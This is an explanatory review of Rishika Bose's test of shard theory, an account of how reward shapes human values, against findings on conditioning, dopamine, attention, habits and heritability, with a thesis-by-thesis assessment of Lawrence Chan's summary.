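# Is shard theory true for humans? Rishika Bose's test of the theory against psychology and neuroscience

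## What does shard theory say about human values, and how did Bose set out to test it?

Shard theory is an account of how values form in agents that learn from reward. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in September 2022. They proposed that a person's values are a collection of learned influences on decisions, which they call shards. Reward builds these up over a lifetime, and particular situations activate them. In *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (June 2024), Rishika Bose compared the theory with what psychology and neuroscience have found about learning. She concluded that it is partly true of people. It captures the role of context in conditioning, or learning by association, but leaves out top-down influences such as conscious goals.

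Pope and Turner came to the subject from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They study humans because human development is the only observed process that reliably produces agents who care about things in the real world and, at least sometimes, about each other. Developers often train AI systems on reward too, so an account of how reward produces human values might also apply to those systems.

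### Reward, credit and the meaning of "value"

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward sometimes follows, and the learning process makes whatever led to the reward more likely next time. A reinforcement event is a single occasion when this happens. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of the agent's recent thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the theory, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward system, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations.

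Pope and Turner do not commit to a particular rule for how the brain assigns credit. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell (2022) guessed that an infant's brain strengthens every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds, except those already running just before then. This rough rule would strengthen a random twitch along with the reach for a lollipop. But the twitch doesn't help bring about the next lollipop, so only the reaching keeps getting stronger over many reinforcement events.

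Shard theory uses the word "value" unusually broadly. Pope and Turner define a value as any contextual influence on decision-making, so a liking for donuts qualifies. They concede that most people would not list donuts among their values, and they prefer the term "donut shard" in such cases. People need not approve of their own values in this sense. A fear of spiders counts because it influences decisions, even though the person who has it would probably be glad to lose it. A value also differs from a utility function, which economists use to rank all possible outcomes on a scale that stays the same in every situation. A shard may affect a decision at the dinner table and have no effect at the office.

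### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory rests on three assumptions that Pope and Turner consider fairly mainstream. The boldest concerns the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They assume that genes may fix its large-scale layout, but that the local connections between neurons start out mostly random, so learning produces most of the brain's circuits. They refer readers to the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes for details. His *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) extends the idea to more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. His main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which are active and useful from birth.

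In Byrnes's account, a cortex that learns from scratch still starts with inborn learning rules, an inborn wiring plan and inborn settings, such as the speed of learning in each region, but it doesn't produce useful output at first. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and anyone would rightly call its singing innate, even though part of its brain had to learn it.

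Byrnes draws some support for his hypothesis from a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He warns that evidence from infants is hard to interpret, since even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes is "not really sure" whether his hypothesis is mainstream among neuroscientists, which is much more cautious than Pope and Turner.

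Turner had already argued from the random cortex, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), that genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear, because no gene can predict where in the cortex the concept of death will form. They can build a circuit that reads signals from a fixed location, such as a detector for cute faces wired to cells in the retina. If he is right, the inborn part of human motivation must be fairly simple, and learning has to supply the rest. One commenter objected that evolution had an obvious way to solve the problem, by connecting newer parts of the brain to older control circuits through signals from inside the body. In the commenter's example, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old fear circuits, and the newer areas learn to predict this. Turner agreed that he should have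 discussed the point, but asked for evidence that the genome gains access to abstract concepts in this way. He put the probability that it has direct access to several such mental events at about 3 percent.

The other two assumptions are easier to accept. One is that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens and corrects itself. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning because the data supply the right answers. Pope and Turner think this produces a person's world model, their internal picture of their surroundings. The other assumption is that the brain also does reinforcement learning, in which genetically hard-coded circuits in the brainstem and midbrain issue rewards, and these strengthen the thoughts that led to them. Pope and Turner suspect that the basic mechanism is crude and that people develop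 smarter credit assignment as they grow. Udell admits that shard theory has no good explanation of how this happens.

Strictly speaking, the "context" that activates a shard is a state of the brain. Whether a circuit fires depends on the signals it receives from other circuits, and the outside world affects it only through those signals. Remembering a pouch of juice can therefore activate some of the same circuits as seeing one.

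### From sugar to juice

Pope and Turner use a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice to illustrate how a shard might form. They offer it as useful speculation and leave out the hedges for brevity.

Suppose a baby's genome specifies one simple circuit, which issues a reward when she is hungry and her taste buds detect sugar. She happens to pick up a juice pouch within easy reach and sips from it. The circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens what she has just done. After some repetitions, she has a reflex to move an arm towards a juice pouch if one is in the centre of her visual field. She does not yet have a mental model of the room, so juice behind her does not affect her behaviour.

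Self-supervised learning meanwhile gives her a rudimentary world model, which now represents the juice behind her back. When she happens to turn round, she sees the pouch, the old reflex makes her grab it, she drinks, and the sugar circuit issues its reward. Credit assignment then strengthens both the turn and the grab in situations where her world model places juice behind her. Repetition ties the learned responses to the model's concept of juice. The juice shard is the whole set of these responses, which all trace back to similar rewards, and each component, such as the original reflex, is a subshard.

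Planning grows out of the same process. If the baby's world model predicts that a movement will bring juice into view, and making that movement has led to reward before, credit assignment strengthens the habit of consulting the prediction. By now the baby has other shards too, including some for friendly adults, and she does badly if she turns towards the juice, then towards an adult, then back again, so her brain has to combine the competing influences into one course of action. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. The juice shard bids for a plan by firing in a way that, in the past, made plans ending in juice more likely to be chosen. Pope and Turner think that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is one, even though the word "bidding" suggests little agents inside the head.

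The story also explains why the shard is supposed to be about juice and not about reward. Credit assignment can strengthen only computations that helped produce the reward. The baby's computations involved the juice pouch, first as an object in view and later as an object in her world model. None had the form "if this will activate my sugar circuit, do it", so credit assignment could not strengthen a computation of that kind. If the same person, grown up, were offered a wire that stimulates the sugar circuit directly (wireheading), her world model would correctly predict that she would drink less juice with the wire in place, so the juice shard would bid against the plan. Udell draws a parallel with heroin, which most people know would powerfully activate their reward circuits but avoid because they foresee what would become of everything else they care about.

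The argument depends on the order of learning. The baby has a concept of juice long before she has one of reward, and Pope and Turner conjecture that this order explains why people become attached to objects in the world. They accept that shards for pleasant experience itself can also form, and that these may partly explain why people seem to value enjoyable experiences for their own sake. The theory therefore allows for a taste for reward, as one shard among many.

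### How far the 2022 account reaches

Pope and Turner apply the same reasoning to adults. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people mostly earned the rewards for helping children face to face, so the shard is strongest when the child is in sight. They also try to show that the theory excludes some possibilities. For example, a shard theorist would expect the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid to be false, because no plausible history of reward would build such an influence.

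Most of this evidence consists of after-the-fact explanations of well-known behaviour, and a theory that allows any contextual influence to count as a value can usually explain behaviour that varies with context. Pope and Turner acknowledge that they could not have predicted how many people would obey in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told volunteers to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. They also report a pigeon experiment whose results seem to conflict with their explanation of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because one has already invested in it.

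Pope and Turner say that their post leaves out several parts of human value formation. People revise their moral views by thinking, sometimes with no outside reward. They absorb values from their culture and by imitating others. Some things that regularly accompany reward also become rewarding themselves, and psychologists call these learned reinforcers. Pope and Turner add that they do not understand how the brain computes the penalty for an embarrassing act. A person who sends a drunken text message may later feel a sting that works as a penalty, yet genes cannot have specified a detector for embarrassing texts. Conscious thought and learning from other people are also central to what Bose finds missing, so part of her criticism concerns gaps that Pope and Turner had already acknowledged.

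### Nine theses and a request for experts

The 2022 post runs to more than 7,000 words, and Bose took her checklist from a shorter text. In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan condensed the theory into nine theses. In plain words, they are:

1. An agent is best understood as a set of shards, learned influences on decisions that particular contexts activate.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and not raw sensations or reward.
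3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor description of what a trained agent ends up pursuing.
5. Agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will take control from the others.
6. An agent's final values depend heavily on the order of its experiences (path dependence) and relatively little on its architecture, the built-in structure of its brain or network.
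7. Trainers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when and for what they give reward.
8. Alignment researchers need not treat goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, as a problem of its own.
9. The theory gives a good account of how people come to have their values.

Chan did not belong to Pope and Turner's group and warned that he had probably misstated their views in places. He wrote for readers with a background in machine learning, and several of the theses are mainly about artificial agents, so anyone who applies the list to people has to adapt it. He had reservations about all nine theses. On the ninth, he added that he was "not super well versed in neuroscience or psychology", could not vouch for the theory in those fields and would like to hear from experts in them.

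Bose quotes that remark and sets out to answer it. She wrote the post as a four-week project for the March 2024 AI Alignment course at BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, and BlueDot lists it among the top submissions. It appeared on the AI Alignment Forum on 14 June 2024 under the handle ErisApprentice, which has since been changed to Rishika. In a comment below the post, she said she had just finished an undergraduate degree in cognitive science.

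Bose's post reviews textbook findings and reports no new experiment. Its sources include her old class notes. The first half surveys human learning, starting with memory, concentrating on conditioning and the brain's reward circuits, and then covering attention, consciousness and emotion. In the second half, she checks whether each of Chan's theses fits these findings. This comparison can reveal a conflict with established findings or a mechanism that the theory lacks, but not how much of human behaviour that mechanism controls. Bose left that question for later posts.

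## What does research on conditioning, reward, attention and emotion show?

Long-term memory includes facts and events that people can put into words, and things they cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. Bose puts conditioning in the second group. It is also the kind of learning closest to how the baby learns about juice. Most of the science in Bose's survey is correct, but she gets several details wrong and leaves out the experiments that bear most directly on her question.

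### Conditioning

In *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), the physiologist Ivan Pavlov describes moving the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that he could count drops of saliva. When he started a metronome that the dog had learned to associate with food, saliva began to flow after nine seconds, and eleven drops fell within 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. This is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another regardless of what the animal does.

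Even the sight of food comes to trigger salivation this way. One of Pavlov's contemporaries raised puppies on milk alone, and at a few months old they did not salivate when he showed them bread or meat. They began to do so only after they had eaten these foods several times. Pavlov's colleagues also paired a new stimulus with the metronome, without food, and the new stimulus came to trigger salivation as well. The metronome's role here is close to that of the learned reinforcers that Pope and Turner left out of their account.

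Operant conditioning concerns actions. Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes and timed how long they took to learn to open the door. Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* quotes his 1911 statement of the law, which holds that responses followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur there. B. F. Skinner later gave rats levers to press and showed that the timing and frequency of reward affect how they respond. Thorndike's law connects a situation with a response, and the animal need not expect any particular result. Credit assignment in shard theory works much like this, except that it strengthens thoughts as well as actions.

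Conditioning doesn't require a sophisticated brain. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2025) modeled on a computer how the cortex might learn associations between stimuli, but they note that mechanisms for conditioning also exist below the cortex and even within single neurons. An animal can therefore acquire a conditioned response without anything like a concept of the object in a world model.

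### The misplaced electrode

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner published the first strong evidence of where reward acts in the brain. Bose writes that Milner, a social scientist with no experience of surgery, put an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain, but she has confused him with Olds. Olds was the psychologist, and he had worked in Harvard's laboratory of social relations, as Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds*. Milner was an electrical engineer who had worked on radar and atomic energy before he became a graduate student, according to McGill University's *Remembering Peter M. Milner (1919–2018)*.

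After Milner taught him to implant electrodes, Olds tried the operation himself, aiming for the reticular formation, a midbrain region involved in arousal. Norgren (2015) explains in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that the electrode in his first rat ended up in the forebrain. The rat died before the tests were over and nobody recovered its brain, so the electrode's location is inferred from an X-ray. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) estimates that it was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus.

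Olds noticed that the rat kept going back to wherever he had switched on the current. He could steer it to another corner within five minutes by rewarding each step with a brief shock. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of each arm. The rat ran to the point halfway down one arm where it received stimulation, and never went on to the food.

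In the 1954 experiment, rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes three hours with the current on, followed by half an hour in which the lever did nothing. Rats with electrodes in the septal area pressed frequently while the current was on. Bose adds that such rats ignored food and water even when close to death, but sessions of this length could not have shown that. The preference is real, however, and *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) also describes rats that pursue stimulation over food and water.

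The first rat to use a lever pressed it about once every five seconds, but when Olds turned off the current, it stopped after about seven more presses and went to sleep. Skinner thought the discovery important but noted "puzzling differences" from behaviour reinforced with food, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022).

Pope and Turner predict that a person deciding in advance would refuse a wire into the reward system. These rats don't contradict that prediction, because they never had to make such a decision. Olds gave them the first shocks, and the stimulation could then reinforce whatever they had been doing.

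### What dopamine does

Bose links the rewarding sites through neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many of these neurons start in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, and reach the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, which contribute to motivation, emotion and planning. In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) challenge researchers' long-held view that rewarding brain stimulation has to act through dopamine neurons.

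Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, and varied both the strength of the stimulation and the amount of work the rats had to do to get it. A drug that blocks the removal of dopamine changed how the rats responded to both. In earlier experiments with electrical stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres, the same drug had changed only the response to the amount of work. The researchers therefore proposed that reward signals travel along parallel pathways, only some of which run through dopamine neurons.

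Dopamine neurons are usually thought to signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, as Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). An unexpected sip of juice makes these neurons fire, but once a cue reliably predicts the juice, they fire at the cue and respond little to the juice itself. Bose leaves out this effect of prediction when she writes that the reward circuits release dopamine every time a person drinks juice.

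*Dopamine release in human associative striatum during reversal learning* (2024) provides some related evidence from people. Participants played a card-guessing game in which the chances of reward sometimes reversed without warning. Brain scans showed dopamine release in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, when the chances reversed. For shard theory, this means that the brain's teaching signal depends partly on what a person already expects, so someone can learn a lot from juice on one occasion and almost nothing from the same juice on another.

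### Attention and the circuit breaker

Bose uses research on attention to explain how a baby in a room full of objects can respond to some of them and ignore the rest. She starts with the neurologist William Seeley, who studied people with frontotemporal dementia. These patients stop responding to their work, their families and social embarrassment. Seeley and his colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks activity across the brain, to identify a salience network that helps select what matters at a given moment.

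In a 2002 review, Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman proposed two attention systems. One lies towards the top of the brain and directs attention according to goals, while the other lies lower down and responds to events. Bose says the review examined the salience network and proposed a second network to go with it, but Seeley's group did not describe the salience network until 2007. *Value-Driven Attentional Priority Signals in Human Basal Ganglia and Visual Cortex* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2014) describes the same division as Corbetta and Shulman, between a dorsal (upper) frontal-parietal network and a ventral (lower) temporal-parietal one. The ventral network comes close to the salience network near the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, but they are not the same.

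Corbetta and Shulman compared the ventral system to a circuit breaker because an important event can interrupt whatever a person has chosen to attend to. Bose gives a good example, the smell of smoke during a lecture. In her conclusion, however, she calls the circuit breaker top-down and uses it to explain how a dieter turns from juice to water. The dieter's case is the reverse, because a goal overrides the response to a stimulus. People can do this, but the circuit breaker is not evidence that they can.

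### What Anderson and colleagues measured

Bose cites *The Role of Dopamine in Value-Based Attentional Orienting* (Anderson, Kuwabara and colleagues, 2016) to connect attention with reward. In her summary, people became faster at finding coloured circles that had earned them money, and the effect was stronger in those who released more dopamine. The experiment had two parts, which her summary combines.

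Twenty healthy adults aged 18 to 31 first searched displays of six coloured circles for a red or a green one, and reported whether the bar inside it was vertical or horizontal. For each participant, a correct answer for one colour earned $1.50 on 80 percent of trials and 25 cents on the rest. The other colour had the opposite odds. Participants became faster when the target was the more valuable colour, but Anderson and colleagues collected no dopamine data during this training.

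The next day, the same people looked for the odd shape out, such as a diamond among circles. They could no longer earn money on individual trials and were told to ignore colour. They did 1,200 trials in each of two brain scans. In one scan, a shape in the formerly high-paying colour appeared as a distraction on a quarter of the trials, and a shape in the low-paying colour on another quarter. The other scan had no distractions. Before each scan, participants were injected with raclopride, a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with it for the same receptors, so less binding in one scan than in the other suggests that the brain released more dopamine during that scan.

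During the first 300 trials, the high-paying colour slowed people down, while the low-paying colour had no reliable effect. Participants who were more distracted by the high-paying colour also tended to release more dopamine in three regions of the right striatum when the distractions were present. Those who resisted the distraction showed a relative drop in dopamine. The main finding is therefore that an old reward interferes with a new task, which supports Bose's point about automatic attention better than faster search would have.

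The evidence for a link with dopamine is weaker. A technical fault left usable scans from only 19 people, and a correlation cannot show that dopamine caused the distraction. *Exploring reward-related attention selectivity deficits in Parkinson's disease* (2021) later tested patients on and off their dopamine medication. The medication made no detectable difference to how much they were distracted by colours that had earlier been rewarded. A simple dopamine account predicts a difference, although these patients may not be a good guide to healthy people because Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system.

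People can become attached to a colour in this way without searching for it. In *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, Bucker and Theeuwes (2016) gave participants automatic rewards after irrelevant colours appeared during a separate task. As the title indicates, the pairing alone was enough. This fits poorly with the idea that reward strengthens only what helped produce it, although the crude credit assignment that Udell imagines would allow for this result.

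The results also complicate Bose's division of attention into bottom-up and top-down. A formerly rewarded colour can attract attention without being especially bright, even when looking at it works against the person's current goal. Failing and Theeuwes (2017), in *Selection history*, therefore treat the lingering effects of past attention and reward as a separate influence. In the model in *From learned value to sustained bias* (2024), goals, physical salience and history all contribute to one map of the places most likely to attract attention. Bose classes conditioned attention as bottom-up, and so doesn't distinguish the influence that most resembles a shard from physical salience.

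### Consciousness and emotion

Bose next turns to consciousness as the source of top-down goals. Global workspace theory compares the mind to a theatre, where attention acts as a spotlight. In this theory, information in the spotlight becomes conscious because it becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. Bose also mentions rival theories and writes that they are all meant to describe how people experience, think, plan and set goals. This overstates their scope, because they are mainly meant to explain why some brain activity comes with experience. A theory could do that without explaining where people's goals come from.

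Her section on emotion relies on Jaak Panksepp, who stimulated animal brains and concluded that mammals share several inborn emotional systems. Bose lists four: seeking, which drives exploration and the pursuit of rewards; fear, which leads to avoidance; rage, which leads to attack; and panic, which leads to distress at separation. Panksepp later added lust, care and play. Care and play matter here because they offer an inborn starting point for friendship and looking after others. Some neuroscientists, including Joseph LeDoux, object that we may learn little about a person's feeling of fear from a rat's circuit for defensive behaviour.

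### Telling a habit from a goal

A rat may press a lever because it wants a food pellet, or because the sight of the lever triggers a habit of pressing. The research so far cannot easily separate these explanations, and Bose's criticism depends on the difference. The simplest test, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, is to make the outcome less attractive and see whether the animal still works for it.

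In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Away from the lever, they made each rat averse to one of the two foods. In the final test, the lever produced no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about it. Rats that had become averse to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than rats averse to the free food. They must have remembered what the lever produced and combined that with their new dislike. Thorndike's law cannot explain this result, because under that law the animal does not learn what outcome its action produces.

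Even so, some of the pressing continued, which Dickinson suspected was habit. Later experiments suggest that cues can help a habit form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), 13 rats learned a task in which a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. After one session, they pressed less if they had already eaten their fill of the reward, but after six sessions, being full no longer made a difference.

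Long practice alone may not be enough to make an action habitual. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) pressed a lever for alcohol over at least 100 sessions, but they still pressed less when they had just drunk alcohol. An animal can also show both habitual and outcome-driven behavior in the same test. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), rats that had become averse to a food kept pressing the lever for it but visited the food tray less often.

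Habits can still change through direct experience. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats that had come to dislike sucrose kept pressing a lever that had delivered it, as long as no more arrived. They pressed less once the lever delivered sucrose again.

Dickinson argues that some habits form because an animal that presses a lever at a constant rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so its knowledge that pressing causes the reward can fade. An experiment with preschool children by Klossek and colleagues in 2011 fits this idea. The children learned two actions that played different video clips. During training, some could choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time. The children then watched one of the clips until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those who had been able to choose favoured the action that played the other clip, while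 the rest used both actions equally.

Researchers often test adults with the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). Suppose option A leads to a green room 70 percent of the time and a blue room 30 percent of the time, and option B has the opposite odds. Each room offers a further choice that may pay money, and the chances of payment drift slowly. A player picks A, ends up in the blue room against the odds, and wins. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will pick A again, while one who uses a model of the task will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to the blue room.

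Daw and colleagues found signs of both reward learning and planning, often in the same person. Activity in the striatum also reflected a mixture of the two, so the brain does not seem to keep them in separate places.

Later work suggests that adults in the laboratory rely on habit less than these results imply. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (2020) that people given fuller instructions relied almost entirely on a model of the task. Some of the apparent habit in earlier experiments may therefore have come from participants who misunderstood the rules. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in people through longer training.

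These experiments support Bose's view that past reward alone does not explain behaviour. They give less support to her emphasis on consciousness, since rats also pass the devaluation test, and researchers can interpret the result without settling whether a rat deliberates. The test depends on whether the animal represents the outcome and uses its current value. The baby in Pope and Turner's story eventually does something similar when she uses her world model to find the juice behind her.

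### From pellets to friendship

Conditioning, learned attention and planning are well established. But the rewards in these experiments were food, sugar, alcohol, electric current, video clips and small sums of money, and most of the learning took days or weeks. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the rewarded colour no longer reliably drew attention after 300 trials without payment. A friendship, by contrast, can last for decades, including long periods when it brings little pleasure.

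None of these experiments measured friendship or honesty, and it isn't obvious how to adapt them to do so. Suppose a woman continues to visit an old friend whose illness has made his company unpleasant. If she used to come for the pleasure of his company, her visits now look like a habit by the logic of outcome devaluation. But she might say that the outcome she wanted was always his welfare. An experimenter would have to know what she values to decide between these descriptions, and that is what the test was supposed to reveal.

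## Which of the theory's nine claims hold up for humans?

Bose agrees with shard theory about the role of context but doubts most of its other claims about people. She rarely gives a plain yes or no, so the verdicts in this table condense her comments. The table omits thesis 8, which is about training AI systems.

| Thesis | Bose's verdict | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents consist of shards that contexts activate | Mostly agrees | Context affects decisions, but conscious thought and emotion also play a part |
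| 2. Most shards concern things in the world model | Doubtful | People can reach for juice by instinct without forming a concept of it |
| 3. Shards bid for plans in ways that reward has shaped | Doubtful | The reward system seems unable to control what becomes conscious |
| 4. The reward function poorly describes what an agent pursues | No clear verdict | Reward is complex, and long-term plans draw mostly on ideas from other people |
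| 5. Agentic shards take control | Disagrees | Conditioned desires often defeat diets and other deliberate plans |
| 6. Values depend on the order of experiences, and little on brain structure | Partly agrees | Experience gives people different tastes, but a dog with human experiences would still have different values |
| 7. Trainers can reliably shape values through reward | Partly agrees | Upbringing affects values, but parents cannot control or predict everything a child learns |
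| 9. The theory explains human values well | Incomplete | It covers context and conditioning but leaves out top-down influences |

Bose's objections to theses 2 and 3 are weaker than they first appear, but her objection to thesis 5 is fairly strong. The most serious evidence against the theory comes from a salt experiment that she does not discuss.

### Concepts and consciousness

Bose is right that people can learn to reach for juice without a concept of juice, but the baby in Pope and Turner's story starts with such a reflex too. Thesis 2 is only about most shards, and Chan adds that some may still concern particular sensations. To refute the thesis, Bose would have to show that most of an adult's learned influences remain reflexes. The two-step experiments suggest that most do not, since well-instructed adults relied almost entirely on a model of the task.

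Bose also tends to assume that having a concept means being conscious of it, but people may be unaware of much of what their world models contain.

Researchers disagree about whether people can learn which actions pay off from cues they do not consciously see. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), participants learned from cues masked so well that nobody could tell them apart. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found that people learned from unseen cues that predicted whether they would win or lose money, but only if their attention was already on the place where the cue appeared. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022), however, reports no learning from unseen cues. Participants' hearts slowed after wrong choices when they could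 see the cues, but responded in the same way to reward and punishment when they could not.

These results make it uncertain whether reward can train people's actions without their awareness, as Bose supposes it can. They matter less to shard theory, which requires the baby's brain to represent juice but does not require her to be aware of the representation.

Thesis 3 also involves consciousness. Chan's example is a juice shard that brings a memory of juice to conscious attention. If recalling the memory has led to plans that ended in juice, reward strengthens the tendency to recall it. Bose replies that the reward system doesn't seem to have a way to control whether a person is conscious of something, but her own survey suggests one. Anderson and colleagues found that a colour that had earned people money kept attracting their attention, and in global workspace theory attention selects what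 becomes conscious. Reward can therefore affect what people are conscious of by affecting what they attend to. Its control is only partial, since Mastropasqua and Turatto's participants could attend to the right place and still not see the cue. But thesis 3 requires only some influence, because a bid just makes some plans more likely.

A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that neuroscientists describe decisions in the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in similar terms. Separate regions of its brain each handle one behaviour, such as fleeing or attaching to a rock, and send competing signals to the striatum, which lets the strongest through. This makes bidding a more plausible description of brains, but it doesn't show that reward taught each region when to bid. Chan notes that shard theorists have not specified what form the bids take or how the planner combines them, so there is not yet much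 for an experiment to test.

### Diets and the sweets aisle

Bose disputes thesis 5, arguing that people would not need to go on diets if a deliberate plan to be healthy always overcame the desire for candy. Addiction is her other example of a conditioned drive that can overwhelm a conscious plan.

Pope and Turner accept that temptation can override a deliberate goal when the two compete directly. They describe a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle so that she won't be tempted. A shopper who only weighed sweets against health could walk past the shelves and buy nothing, so she would have no reason to take the detour. The detour makes sense if seeing sweets activates a shard that is otherwise weak, and if her planning shards can predict this. The theory therefore predicts that a dieter can give in at the shelf.

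Chan's thesis is about the long run. Each time the shopper avoids the aisle, she misses a reward that would have strengthened her sweets shard, while her health shard keeps getting stronger. In his toy model, each shard has a score, and the chance that the agent follows a shard is proportional to *e* raised to its score. If two shards have equal scores, the agent follows each half the time. If the health shard's score then rises by 3 and the sweets shard's score stays the same, the agent follows the sweets shard less than 5 percent of the time.

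This mechanism works only if the weaker shard stops earning rewards. But nobody can avoid food altogether, and a drug user gets a powerful reward from each dose. People who struggle with their weight for decades are good evidence that agentic shards do not always take over, at least within a human lifetime. Chan was unsure about the mechanism and thought shards might merge instead.

Addiction is a less clear counterexample than dieting. Someone who lies, saves money and travels across a city to get a drug is pursuing it strategically, so the craving may itself be an agentic shard by Chan's definition. Bose uses "agentic" to mean conscious self-control, but thesis 5 doesn't imply that the healthier goal will win.

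### A dog's brain in a human body

Bose accepts that experience can make one person love football and another prefer reading, but she doubts that brain structure matters as little as thesis 6 implies. Dogs are fairly intelligent and have most of the same brain parts as people, yet she expects a dog with a person's experiences would still have quite different values.

A commenter named Martin objected that a dog could not have a person's experiences. For instance, people don't value chasing their tails because they have no tails. Bose answered that the dog was only an illustration, and asked whether a human with a dog's brain would grow up with different values. Martin agreed, for two reasons. A dog's brain would probably give different rewards for the taste and smell of food, so the child would become attached to different foods. It would also limit what the child could learn, and a child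 who never learned to read would not come to value reading.

Martin thinks brain structure affects values only through rewards and abilities. For example, he expects deafness to influence a person's values in the same way whether it comes from a defect in the ear or in the brain. He also concedes that Chan's wording could mislead when applied to animals. Chan was thinking of two large artificial networks with different designs, trained on the same data in the same order.

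Thesis 6 survives with this reply, but it explains little about people and dogs, because rewards and abilities are two of the main ways their brains differ. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains how rewards alone could make a large difference. It describes Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly inborn part that steers the learning. Beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks, while human babies have an inborn pull towards faces and voices, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. The essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This finding fits Martin's argument but counts against Pope and Turner's description of the inborn reward circuitry as crude.

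The other half of thesis 6, on the order of experiences, also needs qualifying. Pope and Turner think many human biases arise in almost everyone because people learn in similar ways and in similar surroundings. If so, the order of a person's experiences makes little difference to those biases.

### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a broader case for inborn influences in October 2022. He called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account and argued that research on heritability contradicts it. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, based on 2,748 papers and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49 percent. Those traits included physical ones such as metabolism, but he also gave figures of about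 40 percent for political values and for the main personality traits.

Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, heritability should fall as experience accumulates. For many traits it rises instead. The heritability of intelligence, for example, goes from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values and does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability. He guessed roughly that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values. He saw no reason to think that reward circuits are the same in everyone, and noted that even simple circuits can influence the formation of very complex values. He was also not surprised that heritability rises with age, since reward acts throughout life. Similarly, an artificial agent behaves randomly at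 the start of training, and its reward function shows in its behaviour only later. Byrnes added that people need time to find the ideas and ways of living that suit their inborn rewards.

Pope's reply is convincing on the main point. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people goes with genetic differences, not how the genes act. Mathematical ability is probably heritable too, and hardly anyone thinks that genes encode algebra. But if the theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, the twin studies cannot support it either.

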